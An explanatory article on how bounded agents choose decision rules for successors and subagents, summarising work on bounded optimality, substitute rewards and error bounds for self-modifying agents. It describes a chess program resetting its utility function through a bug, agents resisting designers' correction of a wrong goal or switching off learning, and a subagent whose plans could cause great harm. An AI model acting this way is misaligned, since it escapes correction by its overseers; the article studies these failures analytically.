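# Self-modification and subagent design for agents with bounded computation

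## What does it mean for an agent to choose a decision rule for its successor?

In decision theory, an agent self-modifies when it changes how it will make decisions in future. Subagent design means building or appointing another agent to make some of one's decisions. In both cases, an agent chooses now how later decisions will be made, in situations that have not yet come up. This is hard for an agent with limited time and memory, because it cannot fully work out what a given way of choosing would lead to.

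### Agents, rules and policies

An agent is anything, such as a person, a company or a computer program, that has options, beliefs about where each option leads, and goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses the standard mathematical model from reinforcement learning, in which the agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and the agent acts again. The record of actions and observations so far is called the history.

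A policy is a complete list of what the agent does after each possible history. A decision rule is the procedure by which the agent turns its beliefs and goals into a choice. People often confuse the two, but this subject requires distinguishing them. The chess rule "Look three moves ahead and take the line that wins most material" fits in a sentence, while the policy it produces has an entry for every position that could arise. Different rules can also produce the same policy. A program that calculates each move would play exactly the same chess as a table that stores the program's results. Everitt and colleagues point out that any policy is the best one for some set of goals, namely goals that reward doing whatever the policy prescribes, so behaviour alone does not determine which rule produced it.

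The textbook rule is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and an option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a courier can take the motorway or the ring road. The ring road always gets the parcel there slightly late, which she values at 6. The motorway gets it there on time (10) with probability 0.7 and leaves her stuck in a jam (0) with probability 0.3. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is higher than 6, so she takes the motorway. If the chance of a jam rose to one half, the motorway's expected utility would fall to 5 and she should take the ring road.

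### When the calculation is out of reach

A bounded agent has too little time or memory to work out everything its decision depends on, and every real agent is bounded in most of its decisions. As Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) note in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, textbook decision theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows. They describe several kinds of cases where this assumption fails.

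The simplest problem is that finding the best choice can take too long. A courier with sixty parcels who wants the shortest round may know every distance exactly, so that no probability is involved, but she can visit the addresses in about 8 × 10⁸¹ different orders, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some methods avoid listing every order, but no known method is both fast and certain to find the shortest round for every large set of addresses.

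Sometimes the obstacle is a single mathematical fact that the agent has not computed. For example, the safety of an encryption method that a bank is considering may depend on whether some mathematical claim is true. The answer already follows from things the bank knows, so the bank cannot give the claim a probability between 0 and 1, as it could for rain tomorrow. In ordinary probability theory, every provable claim has probability 1 and every refutable claim has probability 0, whether or not anyone has found the proof. The same problem arises in a bet on a remote digit of π. In such cases, following the textbook rule just means working out the answer.

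An agent's environment can contain a prediction of the agent itself. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a program that must choose between two options. Option A gives a certain reward of ½. Option B gives a reward of 1 if the program, run on this very problem, chooses A, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the program knows all the consequences of its own code, including which option it will take. If it knows that it will take A, then B is worth 1 and it should take B. If it knows that it will take B, then B is worth 0 and it should take A. Either way its choice contradicts its knowledge, so no program can have complete knowledge and follow the textbook rule of taking the option worth more. A faster computer would not help, unlike in the courier's round. Oesterheld and colleagues grant that the example is artificial, but they see its ingredients in any game between players who reason about each other,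 since each player's prospects then depend on what the other expects them to do.

Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory can state the best way to use a given amount of computing, say ten hours, on whatever problem turns up. If they are right, a bounded agent cannot get the ideal rule for its computing power from a theory, so it has to choose among rules without being able to work out fully how well each would perform.

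### One choice in three forms

The choice of a decision rule comes up in at least three settings: when an agent rewrites itself, when it builds a successor, and when it appoints a subagent to make some of its decisions. A successor is the agent that acts later in the original agent's place, whether it is a rewritten version of the original or a new program.

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, each action consists of something to do in the world and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. An agent modifies itself when it names a policy other than its current one. The model covers both self-modification and building a successor, because it applies whether or not the next policy runs in the same machine or anyone would call its owner the same agent. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, reach a similar view by starting from an agent that is part of the world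 it acts on. To such an agent, they argue, a future self is one more part of that world, and there is "no deep difference" between building a successor with one's goals and keeping one's own goals over time. They treat both as principal–agent problems, in which one party must get another to act on its behalf, and compare them with the succession of kings.

Choosing a full policy for a successor, rather than a rule, is impractical because the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of possible observations. With two possible actions and a single decision, there are two options to compare. If the successor will first see one of ten possible observations, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign actions to observations, and with thirty there are more than a billion. Demski and Garrabrant raise this as a difficulty for any theory that requires an earlier, smaller self to choose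 all of a later self's responses. A bounded agent can avoid part of the difficulty by giving the successor a short procedure for choosing an action once it sees the observation. Similarly, someone driving to an unfamiliar city plans the route beforehand and works out the individual steps on arrival.

A chooser may also want to bind its successor, which means fixing a later choice in advance so that the successor cannot depart from it. A card game from Demski and Garrabrant shows how this can help. Alice draws a card, High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is High, under a scoring scheme that makes honesty his best strategy, and Alice pays *p*² dollars whichever card she drew. If Alice never shows her card, *p* stays at ½ and she always pays 25 cents. If she shows Low cards, she pays nothing when she draws Low. But Bob reasons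 well about Alice, so he then infers that a hidden card is High, and she pays a dollar when she draws High, for an average of 50 cents. Alice would therefore like to bind herself to secrecy before the deal, although once she held a Low card she would want to be free to show it.

One practical difference between the settings is whether the chooser survives. After an agent thoroughly rewrites itself, no agent with the old rule remains to notice a mistake, and the new agent judges any further rewrite by its new standards. An agent that appoints a subagent normally stays around and may be able to watch it, overrule it or dismiss it, but the two may work at cross purposes. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that wants to save the world and starts a subagent concerned only with making money. The subagent may propose plans that look like ways of making money but would destroy the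 world in the process. Building a new program as a successor can resemble either case, depending on whether the builder keeps running.

The other difference is in computing power. Someone who designs the controller of a cheap heating system can compute far more than the controller ever will, and can work out how a simple rule would behave in a thousand houses. By contrast, the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, could not foresee its moves. According to the online article *Vingean reflection*, they had a well-founded but abstract belief that its moves would tend towards winning, based on how the program searched. In the paper *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares study the extreme version, where an agent must reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. A person who expects to have thought longer by tomorrow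 faces a mild form of the same problem.

### Stability, and the changes on offer

A decision rule is stable under self-modification if agents that follow it do not prefer to replace it when they can. Researchers say that such a rule "tiles". According to the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, the word refers to an agent that makes a similar agent, which makes another, and so on, like a repeating pattern. Tiling theorems state conditions under which this happens.

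The phrase "when they can" in the definition makes a rule's stability depend on which changes are available to the agent. Suppose Alice decides card by card, and before the deal someone offers her a way to bind herself. She takes it, so her rule is unstable relative to a set of changes that includes binding. Without the offer, the same rule counts as stable because she has nothing to change to. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the set of changes is explicit because an agent can only adopt policies that have names. If only one policy has a name, the agent cannot modify itself. There are always more policies than names, because actions include naming policies.

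*Reflective stability*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, also notes that an agent can be stable in one respect but not another. It may be content with its goals but dissatisfied with how it forms beliefs. Some formal results cover only particular respects. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers an agent that rewrites itself only for a strict gain in value, a reasonable condition because rewriting takes effort, and shows that such an agent will change neither its utility function nor how it discounts later rewards. Everitt and colleagues drop the strict-gain condition. Their agent may rewrite itself when it is indifferent, but every policy it actually adopts still chooses the best actions by the original standard. Their proof requires an agent that foresees the effects of each rewrite, judges them by its current utility function, and always finds the best option.

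Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification to itself at any time, as do Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. Both papers present this as an overestimate of what is realistic. Tětek and colleagues think the assumption is less far-fetched than it sounds, since an agent may change itself indirectly, by influencing its operator or exploiting a bug, and small powers of this kind may add up over a long period. They also concede that nobody has clearly distinguished self-modification from ordinary action for an agent embedded in its environment. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, a program that improves with practice has not modified itself, because a single policy already specifies what it will do after each possible course of experience.

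### Performing well, being chosen and being kept

A decision rule can be stable without being good. Arbital's entry illustrates this with an agent that values only paperclips and builds only other agents that value paperclips. Its goal is stable, whatever anyone else thinks of it. One can ask three separate questions about a rule: how well it performs, whether a given agent would pick it, and whether an agent already following it would keep it.

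A chess program described by Everitt and colleagues shows that the rule that performs best, the rule an agent picks, and a rule that is stable can differ. Its designers reward it for winning, but a bug in the text interface lets it submit a command that resets its utility function so that every outcome gets the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues define performance as expected utility under the original function, so the program performs best by ignoring the bug and playing chess. Which rule it picks depends on how it evaluates the future. If it scores each future by the utility function it will have at that time, it submits the command. If it scores each future by its current function, it leaves the bug alone, because it predicts that its later self would no longer care about winning. Once the program has submitted the command, every outcome scores the same, so it has no reason to change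 again, and its new rule is stable even though it plays terrible chess or none.

In Alice's game, which rule performs best can also depend on when one compares them. Averaged over both cards, keeping her card secret leaves Alice 25 cents better off than showing it. Once she holds a Low card, and if Bob's expectations are already fixed, showing it leaves her better off by the same amount.

An agent that calculates without error and scores the future by its present goals will pick the rule that performs best by its own beliefs. A bounded agent may not, because it has to estimate how well each rule would perform. For example, a courier who cannot find the shortest route through sixty addresses also cannot work out exactly which method of planning routes would serve her best over a year. She may pick a method that does worse than the one she already had.

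## What rule should a designer give to a subagent with little computing power?

A designer with more computing power than the subagent can try out different programs before installing one. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposes a standard for this choice called bounded optimality. The designer should install the program that has the highest expected utility, in the environments where the subagent will work, of all the programs its machine can run.

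### The best program for a given machine

Write M for the machine, L for the set of programs it can run, and p(E) for the probability that the subagent will work in environment E. U is the designer's utility for the whole course of events that follows. The value of a program l is

V(l, M) = Σ p(E) × U(what happens when M runs l in E),

summed over the possible environments, and a bounded-optimal program is

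l_opt = the program l in L for which V(l, M) is highest.

Slow thinking lowers V automatically, because the world changes while the machine computes. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on the clock. By the textbook standard, an agent should use the best conceivable mapping from observations to moves, but usually no program on M can compute it in time. Bounded optimality compares only programs that M can run. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Very few play legal chess, but the number is finite, so at least one has the best expected score against a given set of grandmasters, though Russell and Subramanian have not identified it.

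They rate programs rather than single acts because the designer controls only the program. A change that improves one move may slow the program down or worsen its play in other positions, so correcting moves one at a time can make the program worse overall. This also means that a good program will sometimes act badly. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) describes a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, lies within five miles of her conference, has three stars and offers breakfast. She may miss an excellent $100 room six miles away and end up in a mediocre one, yet her rule could still be the best one for someone with little time to search. Many theorists conclude that the booking was rational. Thorstad disagrees and wants to assess the act separately from the way of deciding. That seems right for a designer too, since a bad act is a reason to look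 for a better program even though there may not be one.

Limiting the choice to programs can also change which strategy is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the game is repeated and players with unlimited computing power know the number of rounds, they betray each other in every round in equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player must send a simple automaton to play, and its number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

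### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads postcodes and drops letters into bins. A letter is worth 1 in the right bin, 0 in the wrong bin, and something in between in a reject bin. The machine has several neural networks for reading the postcodes, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to act on the recommendation of the best network that has finished.

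If the designer knows exactly when the next letter will come, the best program is the most accurate network that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second of running time reduces the value by a fixed amount, the best program is the network with the highest accuracy after that reduction. If the deadline is unpredictable, running several networks in turn can be better than running any one alone. Suppose a fast network is right 40% of the time and takes 1 second, while a slow one is right 80% of the time and takes 5 seconds. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and rejecting a letter has a value of zero. The fast network alone finishes in time with probability 0.9, so its value is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The slow one alone has a value of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If the machine runs the fast one and then the slow one, they finish after 1 and 6 seconds,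 and the value is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52.

Russell and Subramanian simulated a letter sorter with 40 networks. They assumed that letters arrive at random and that accuracy rises with running time *t* as 1 − e^(−0.9*t*). The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence had an advantage of about 7% on the same hardware. The advantage grew when arrival times varied more. Because the accuracy formula is an assumption, the 7% is only an illustration and is weak evidence about real sorting offices.

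The designer can find the best sequence with a manageable amount of computation. At least one optimal sequence runs the networks in increasing order of accuracy, so she can ignore all other orders. That leaves 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion, but a standard method that builds the best long sequences out of the best short ones needs only on the order of a million steps. She doesn't need perfect information either. Suppose she trains the networks on examples, so that each is at most ε worse than the best network with the same running time, and her estimates of their accuracy are off by at most ε_q. Her program is then at most ε + 2ε_q worse than the best one. With a finite sample of examples, these guarantees hold only with high probability.

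For richer sets of programs, Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve, and they define a weaker property. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. A program l is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every program l′ and every n above n₀,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n),

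where kM is the same machine made k times faster. In other words, a faster machine, by some fixed factor, would make up for everything that is wrong with the program. Computer scientists ignore constant factors in the same way when they compare algorithms.

The weaker property lets a designer build one program for many kinds of time pressure. She takes the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on units of time, and has the machine run them in that order. If the real deadline is *t*, the shortest deadline in the series that is at least *t* is less than 2*t*. Each program takes half as long as the next, so running every program up to and including the one for that deadline takes less than 4*t*. On a machine four times as fast, the series therefore has an answer by time *t* that is at least as good as that of a program built for deadline *t*. However, the definition sets no limit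 on k, so a program could qualify even if it needed a machine a thousand times as fast, which wouldn't help a designer who has to use a cheap chip.

### Deciding how to decide

Finding the best program is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the problem the program is meant to solve. A designer may not mind, because she does the search once and the sorter then handles millions of letters. But an agent that chooses a rule for itself, to use on a single decision, must draw on the same limited computation for both the choice of rule and the decision. It seems that the agent should first work out how much effort to put into choosing a rule, but working that out also takes effort, and so on without end.

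The statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary rationality from type II rationality, which he defined in 1971 as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian, who quote this definition, take this to mean that a rational chess program examines whichever positions lead it to the best move within the time limit. Unlike the textbook rule, this definition accounts for the computation used in deliberation, but it ignores the computation needed to find out which positions are worth examining. A program that examined only the right positions would need a supervisor that already had a great deal of information about the answer.

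Russell and Wefald made the idea practical by evaluating one computation at a time. The value of a computation is the expected value of the agent's choice after doing it, minus the expected value of the choice it would make now, minus the utility lost to the delay. The courier chose the motorway for its expected utility of 7. Suppose she has traffic tables from which she could work out whether it will jam. She could then take the motorway when it is clear and the ring road when it is not, which has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. The calculation is therefore worth 1.8, minus whatever utility she loses to the delay. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarises part of Russell and Wefald's book, says that computing is pointless when the delay loses more than the computation gains, or when the result cannot change the agent's choice. The second case would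 apply if the ring road were worth nothing to the courier, because she would take the motorway whatever the tables showed.

But the courier needed another calculation to get the figure of 1.8. Russell and Wefald's answer was to work out some of this in advance, so that the agent can estimate a computation's effect with little work at run time. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, study how to divide time between planning a computation and carrying it out, and treat the time spent finding that division as constant. Russell and Subramanian see no reason to think such approximations are optimal, but they can still be good. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) took a method that learns when to compute and tested it on three problems: when to stop, how to share computation among options, and how to plan. It came close to the optimum on all three, and it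 remained useful in a simulated emergency even after they counted its overhead.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, treats the regress as a question about economic models. Suppose a person gets $100 for choosing option 0, while option 1 pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. He could choose immediately or test the number first. He may be unsure how long a test would take, so he could also compare tests, or buy a book of algorithms to help him compare them. Lipman adds these possibilities to the list of options level by level, and each level brings new uncertainty and new ways to reduce it. He asks whether there is a list that already contains every way of reducing the uncertainty about its own members.

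Lipman proves that a complete list of options, including ways of deciding, exists if no single computation can draw on too much of the agent's uncertainty at once. Levels 1, 2, 3 and so on are generally not enough, because a procedure that uses one computation from every level belongs to none of them and is still a new option after all the finite levels are complete. Lipman therefore continues the construction through the infinite ordinals until no new options appear. The agent then takes whatever looks best to him on the finished list, which already covers every question about how to decide.

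The result shows that an economist can consistently describe someone as boundedly rational and as choosing the best procedure by his own lights. Only the economist has to go through the infinite construction. The result offers little practical advice, because the proof does not show how to construct the list and takes the agent's perceptions as given, however wrong they are. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. Thorstad objects that the effort of solving these problems rises quickly with each level while the benefit shrinks, so the infinite versions become less and less relevant to the problems a bounded agent faces. A designer also needs to know which program will actually do well, whereas Lipman's agent only picks what seems best to him.

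For a subagent, Russell and Subramanian's proposal looks like the most useful of these. It counts any reasoning about reasoning as part of the program, so the best program does exactly as much of it as is worth the computing time. The designer then faces the regress instead, and has to stop searching for better programs without proof that it is the right time to stop.

### A goal that differs from the designer's

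A designer can choose what goal to give a subagent. Giving it the designer's own goal can be a mistake if the subagent cannot plan far enough ahead to pursue that goal.

A planner might start in a corridor with a prize worth 10 four steps to its right and a crumb worth 1 one step to its left. Taking either ends the run. The planner adds up the rewards it can reach in two steps, makes the first move of the best plan, and then plans again. Only the crumb is within two steps of the start, so the planner takes it. If the designer adds a reward of 2 for entering the square two steps to the right of the start, the planner moves to that square instead, because 2 is more than 1. The prize is then two steps away, and the planner goes on to take it. The added reward gets the designer 10 instead of 1, even though the designer places no value on the square itself.

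Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, formulate this as a general problem. Let G(R, θ) be an agent that pursues reward function R, where θ stands for the rest of its design, such as how far it looks ahead. Let F(h) be the value to the designer of a history h. From a set of available reward functions, the designer looks for

R* = the R for which the expected value of F(h) is highest when G(R, θ) acts.

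The designer's goal fixes F, and only the agent's reward varies. R* never does worse than the designer's own reward function, because the set includes that function. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that R* does strictly better for many environments and kinds of limit, even when the designer has also chosen the best available θ.

In Sorg and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a grid of three dead-end corridors, and the designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten. Whenever the bird eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and reaching it can require looking eight steps ahead. The substitute rewards could add a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same situation, which makes it search the corridors systematically. The researchers optimised the reward separately for each planning depth. At depth 0 the bird moves at random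 and no reward can help it. At depth 8 or more it plans perfectly with the designer's reward, so a substitute cannot improve on it. At the depths in between, the substitute helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

Three further experiments used birds that could plan any number of steps ahead but had incomplete or inaccurate information about their world. In the first, the bird could not see the worm until it reached the worm's location. In the second, the bird could not distinguish two places inside a dark room. In the third, a fan blew the bird away from the worm, but the bird's model assumed that its movements did not depend on where the worm was. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per step.

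| World | Random moves | Designer's reward | Best substitute | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

In the hidden-worm world, the reference agent has no such limits and remembers where it has looked. In the dark-room and fan worlds, it is the best agent that avoids the trouble spot. With the designer's reward, the bird in the hidden-worm world ate about two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than a bird moving at random, because it planned with a model that could not predict where the food was. In the dark-room and fan worlds, the best substitute rewards penalised the bird for visiting places where its model made errors, so it took a longer route around them.

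In the fifth experiment, an agent had to learn by trial and error to swing the tip of a two-jointed arm above a line, a standard test problem. Rewarding the height of the tip as well as success improved learning at every level of detail in the agent's representation except the coarsest.

Sorg and colleagues designed the first four worlds themselves, and they found the substitute rewards by simulating many agents in the same worlds where they then tested them. A designer without a good simulator, or the computing power to run it many times, could not find rewards this way. Their comparison also used an ordinary choice of θ instead of the best one, so part of the gain might be available by other means.

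The deep-planning bird illustrates why the advantage should disappear as the limits on computation are removed. An agent without those limits that pursues the designer's own goal already achieves that goal as well as any agent can. In the corridor, a planner that looks four steps ahead sees the prize from the start, so the reward on the marked square is unnecessary.

### When the substitute stops serving the designer

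Suppose somebody removes the prize from the corridor. A planner with the designer's goal would take the crumb. The planner with the extra reward walks to the marked square, where it can collect 2 again by stepping off and back on. The crumb is three steps away, too far for it to see, so it goes back and forth for the rest of the run and the designer gets nothing. If the designer had set the extra reward at 12, the planner would do this even with the prize in view, since 12 in two steps is more than 10.

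This is the same problem as with Demski and Garrabrant's money-making subagent, except that here the designer chose the wrong goal deliberately and for good reasons. Rewards that fit one set of limits may also fit badly once the subagent has better equipment. In the hidden-worm world, the best reward put a weight of 0.989 on doing something new and 0.147 on eating. If the owner later gave that bird better eyes and a memory, it would probably still spend much of its time exploring instead of eating. The designer also can't count on the subagent to correct this. Everitt and colleagues' analysis implies that an agent that judges changes by its current goal has no reason to give that goal up. If the agent can rewrite itself, errors in the goal may do more harm.

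Some evidence suggests that substitute rewards can still work when the surroundings change. Sorg and colleagues tested the reward they had optimised for the dark room in the fan world. The bird got 0.0782 worms per step with it, against 0.0806 with the reward optimised for the fan world. Rounding the weights made almost no difference. But this is a mild test, because the remedy in both worlds is to avoid the place that the bird cannot model.

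Later work has looked for ways to find such rewards with less computation and to use them more safely. The survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) reports that Sorg and colleagues later developed a more practical method that improves the reward in small steps, and that others used extra rewards to coordinate several agents. It also mentions work on how an agent should divide its computation between improving its reward and planning its next actions, which brings the regress back inside the subagent.

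Another paper by Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), cited in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023), compares substitute rewards with leaf-evaluation heuristics, the estimates that a chess program attaches to the positions where its search stops. A reward can play the same role as such an estimate if it equals the change in the estimate at each step. Over a whole plan, these rewards add up to the final estimate minus the initial one. A planner that returns to where it began therefore gains nothing from them, which removes the incentive to step on and off the marked square. This does not correct out-of-date estimates, which in the corridor would still lead the planner to an empty square.

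A designer can also take options away. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) studies planners who give extra weight to immediate costs and know they will do so again later. To get such a planner to a goal, the designer can either spread rewards along the routes or close some routes and put the whole reward at the end. Closing routes never requires a larger total reward than spreading rewards does, and it sometimes works where no spreading of the same total would. In one example, the planner gives immediate costs four times their normal weight and the total reward is 52. The planner reaches the goal if some routes are closed, but no division of the 52 is enough if all of them are open. The result does not carry over directly to a planner that looks two steps ahead, because the planners in the paper are biased rather than short-sighted. In the corridor, though,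 blocking the way to the crumb would leave the planner with no rival reward to collect. It would wander until it reached the prize, and it would have no goal of its own to pursue once the prize was gone.

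## Does an imperfect agent get worse if it can rewrite itself?

Being able to rewrite itself does not harm an agent that always finds the best option and values the future correctly. Everitt and colleagues proved this for a model in which each action also sets the agent's next policy. A bounded agent sometimes misses the best option, and in the same model, even a tiny error of this kind can eventually make it lose everything it could still have achieved. The loss from small errors in its beliefs or goals, however, has a limit that does not grow over time.

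### The perfect case

At each step of the model, the agent receives a utility between 0 and 1. It gives later steps less weight, using a discount factor γ below 1. If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 counts for 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. The highest possible discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in this example, which the agent gets if the utility is 1 at every step forever.

An agent that is about to name its next policy has to settle which utility function to score later steps by, and which policy to expect in charge when they come. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent that settle this differently. Suppose an agent has policy π and utility function u, and it considers an action that would install policy π′ or utility function u′. It values the action by the average, over the possible next observations, of

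- u′ + γV(π) if it is hedonistic,
- u + γV(π) if it is ignorant,
- u + γV(π′) if it is realistic.

The first term is the utility of the current step. V is the value of all later steps if the policy in brackets makes the choices.

The version of the chess program that resets its own utility function is hedonistic. The reset gives it the maximum of 10, and Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent rates no other policy higher in any environment. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function but expects its present policy to keep making the choices, whatever policy it names as a replacement. All rewrites therefore look equally good to it, and it may adopt a ruinous one by accident, for example by damaging its own circuits. An agent could value the future this way even if it knew that it could modify itself. Only the realistic agent both scores the future by its present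 utility function and expects the policy it names to take over.

The main theorem is that a realistic agent with an optimal policy hands control only to policies that also act optimally. Suppose the current policy acts optimally but considers handing control to one that would act badly after some possible next observation. Keeping the current policy would be strictly better after that observation and at least as good after all the others. Because the agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, handing over has a lower expected value, so an optimal policy would not do it. The same argument then applies to the successor's own choice of successor. An adopted policy may still contain bad instructions, but only for situations the agent will never reach.

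Designers may not want this kind of stability, since the agent will also resist their attempts to correct a wrong goal. Everitt and colleagues also mention that agents meant to learn their goals over time may rewrite themselves to stop learning. Trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility by the agent's own beliefs, so a realistic agent may also switch off exploration, even when its beliefs are wrong and exploring would have corrected them.

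### Rewrites that the world does not notice

The theorem depends on an assumption called modification-independence. If two histories have the same observations and the same actions in the world, the agent must assign them the same utility and make the same predictions after both, even if it ran different policies along the way. This means the agent neither likes nor dislikes a rewrite for its own sake, and it expects the world to react only to what it does.

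A designer could try to prevent bad rewrites by dropping the first half of the assumption and giving the agent a utility function that punishes every rewrite. Everitt and colleagues object that their theorem makes this unnecessary for a perfect agent, and that some rewrites are useful, such as one that makes a program faster without changing its behaviour. It may be hard to write a utility function that permits only the useful ones.

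They describe the half about predictions as mainly technical, and reasonable as long as the environment cannot see inside the agent. It fails in Alice's card game if Bob can tell that she has bound herself to secrecy, because his guess then depends on her policy as well as on the cards she shows. Decision theorists make related "fairness" assumptions when they compare decision theories. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) also makes a related assumption about systems that combine a fixed language model with prompts, tools and code that the system can change. In its basic setting, users' tasks come from the same distribution however the system has changed. That seems doubtful over long periods, since people would probably bring harder tasks to a system that had improved. The paper separately treats tasks that change over time or respond to the system.

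The model also assumes that choosing an action takes no time, so two programs that choose the same actions count as the same policy even if one runs twice as fast. This excludes speed, one of the main reasons a bounded agent would have for rewriting itself.

### Four kinds of imperfection

Tětek and colleagues keep the realistic agent and the assumption of modification-independence, but allow the agent to be imperfect in one of four ways. It may choose options slightly worse than the best, or it may choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. They work out the most the agent can lose in each case. They count the loss from step t onwards and value it as of step t, so a loss in the distant future counts in full once t reaches that step.

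| Imperfection | Size of the error | Largest loss from step t onwards | With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | The first choice is at most ε below the best in total value | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, rising to 10 at step 67 |
| Utility | The utility of each step is wrong by at most ε | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 |
| Belief | The probability of any event at the next step is wrong by at most ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 1.65 |
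| Discounting | The agent uses γ, but the correct factor is the larger γ* | About (2γ*^k − 1)/(1−γ*), where γ^k = ½ | 87 out of a possible 100, if γ* = 0.99 |

The same ε means different things in different rows. An optimisation error of 0.01 is a hundredth of one step's utility, counted once over the agent's whole future, while a utility error of 0.01 is that much at every step. So the optimisation error is by far the smallest of the four at the start.

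The bound for utility errors comes from adding up the errors at each step. An error of ε at every step makes the agent misjudge the total value of any policy by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 here. It might overrate the policy it picks by 0.1 and underrate the best one by 0.1, so it can lose 0.2. It loses this much if one action is worth 1 per step and another is worth 0.98, but the agent thinks both are worth 0.99 and always takes the second. A designer who gives a subagent a substitute reward introduces such an error on purpose.

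Errors in the agent's beliefs build up as it looks further ahead. With ε = 0.01, its forecast of the whole course of events may be wrong by about 10 percentage points after ten observations and by 63 after a hundred. Discounting limits the damage because the agent gives little weight to distant steps, where its forecasts are worst. It misjudges the value of any policy by at most 0.83 and, as before, can lose up to twice that much.

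Impatience can lose the agent far more utility. With γ = 0.9, the next six or seven steps count as much as all later steps together. The agent may therefore choose a utility of 1 on each of those steps and 0 afterwards over 0 on those steps and 1 on every later step. If the correct factor is 0.99, the agent gains about 6 and gives up about 94. A bound that does not grow can therefore still be very large.

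The ability to self-modify does not increase the worst-case loss in any of these three cases. Tětek and colleagues also consider random errors that can fall in either direction. In a simple example with random errors in utility, the agent loses on average a quarter of the worst-case amount. In an example with random errors in belief, the average loss is within a factor of 16 of the upper bound.

### How an error of choice can grow

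An ε-optimiser is an agent whose choice has an expected value at most ε below the best available. Theorem 7 of Tětek and colleagues concerns a self-modifying agent that is an ε-optimiser at the start. The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that, on average, the policy in charge at step t will lose δ from then on. Seen from step 1, discounting shrinks this loss to γ^(t−1)δ, so the agent's first choice was at least that far below the best. But the first choice was at most ε below the best. Hence

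γ^(t−1)δ ≤ ε, and so δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1).

The other half of the bound holds because no agent can lose more than the maximum total, 1/(1 − γ). Modification-independence is needed because the best value still attainable at step t must not depend on the agent's earlier policies.

The bound on the agent's loss grows exponentially, by a ninth at every step when γ = 0.9. From 0.01 at step 1 it reaches 0.21 at step 30, more than the loss the same ε can cause as an error of utility. At step 50 it is 1.75, more than the loss from the same ε as an error of belief, and at step 67 it reaches its ceiling of 10. Better optimisation delays this surprisingly little. If the agent's first choice were a hundred times closer to the best, with ε = 0.0001, the bound would still reach the ceiling at step 111. Greater patience delays it more. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the ceiling is 100 and the bound reaches it at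 step 918.

Tětek and colleagues show that the upper bound is nearly tight by constructing an agent that comes close to it. The environment always returns the same observation, and action 1 has a utility of 1 while action 0 has a utility of 0. The agent has an infinite sequence of policies, each of which specifies the next as its successor. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the first 66 policies choose action 1 and all later ones choose action 0. Measured from the start, the loss is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, which is just under 0.01, so the agent is an ε-optimiser. At step 50 its expected loss from then on is 1.67, close to the bound of 1.75, and at step 67 it loses all the utility it could still have gained. In general, the loss in this construction is at least γ times the bound.

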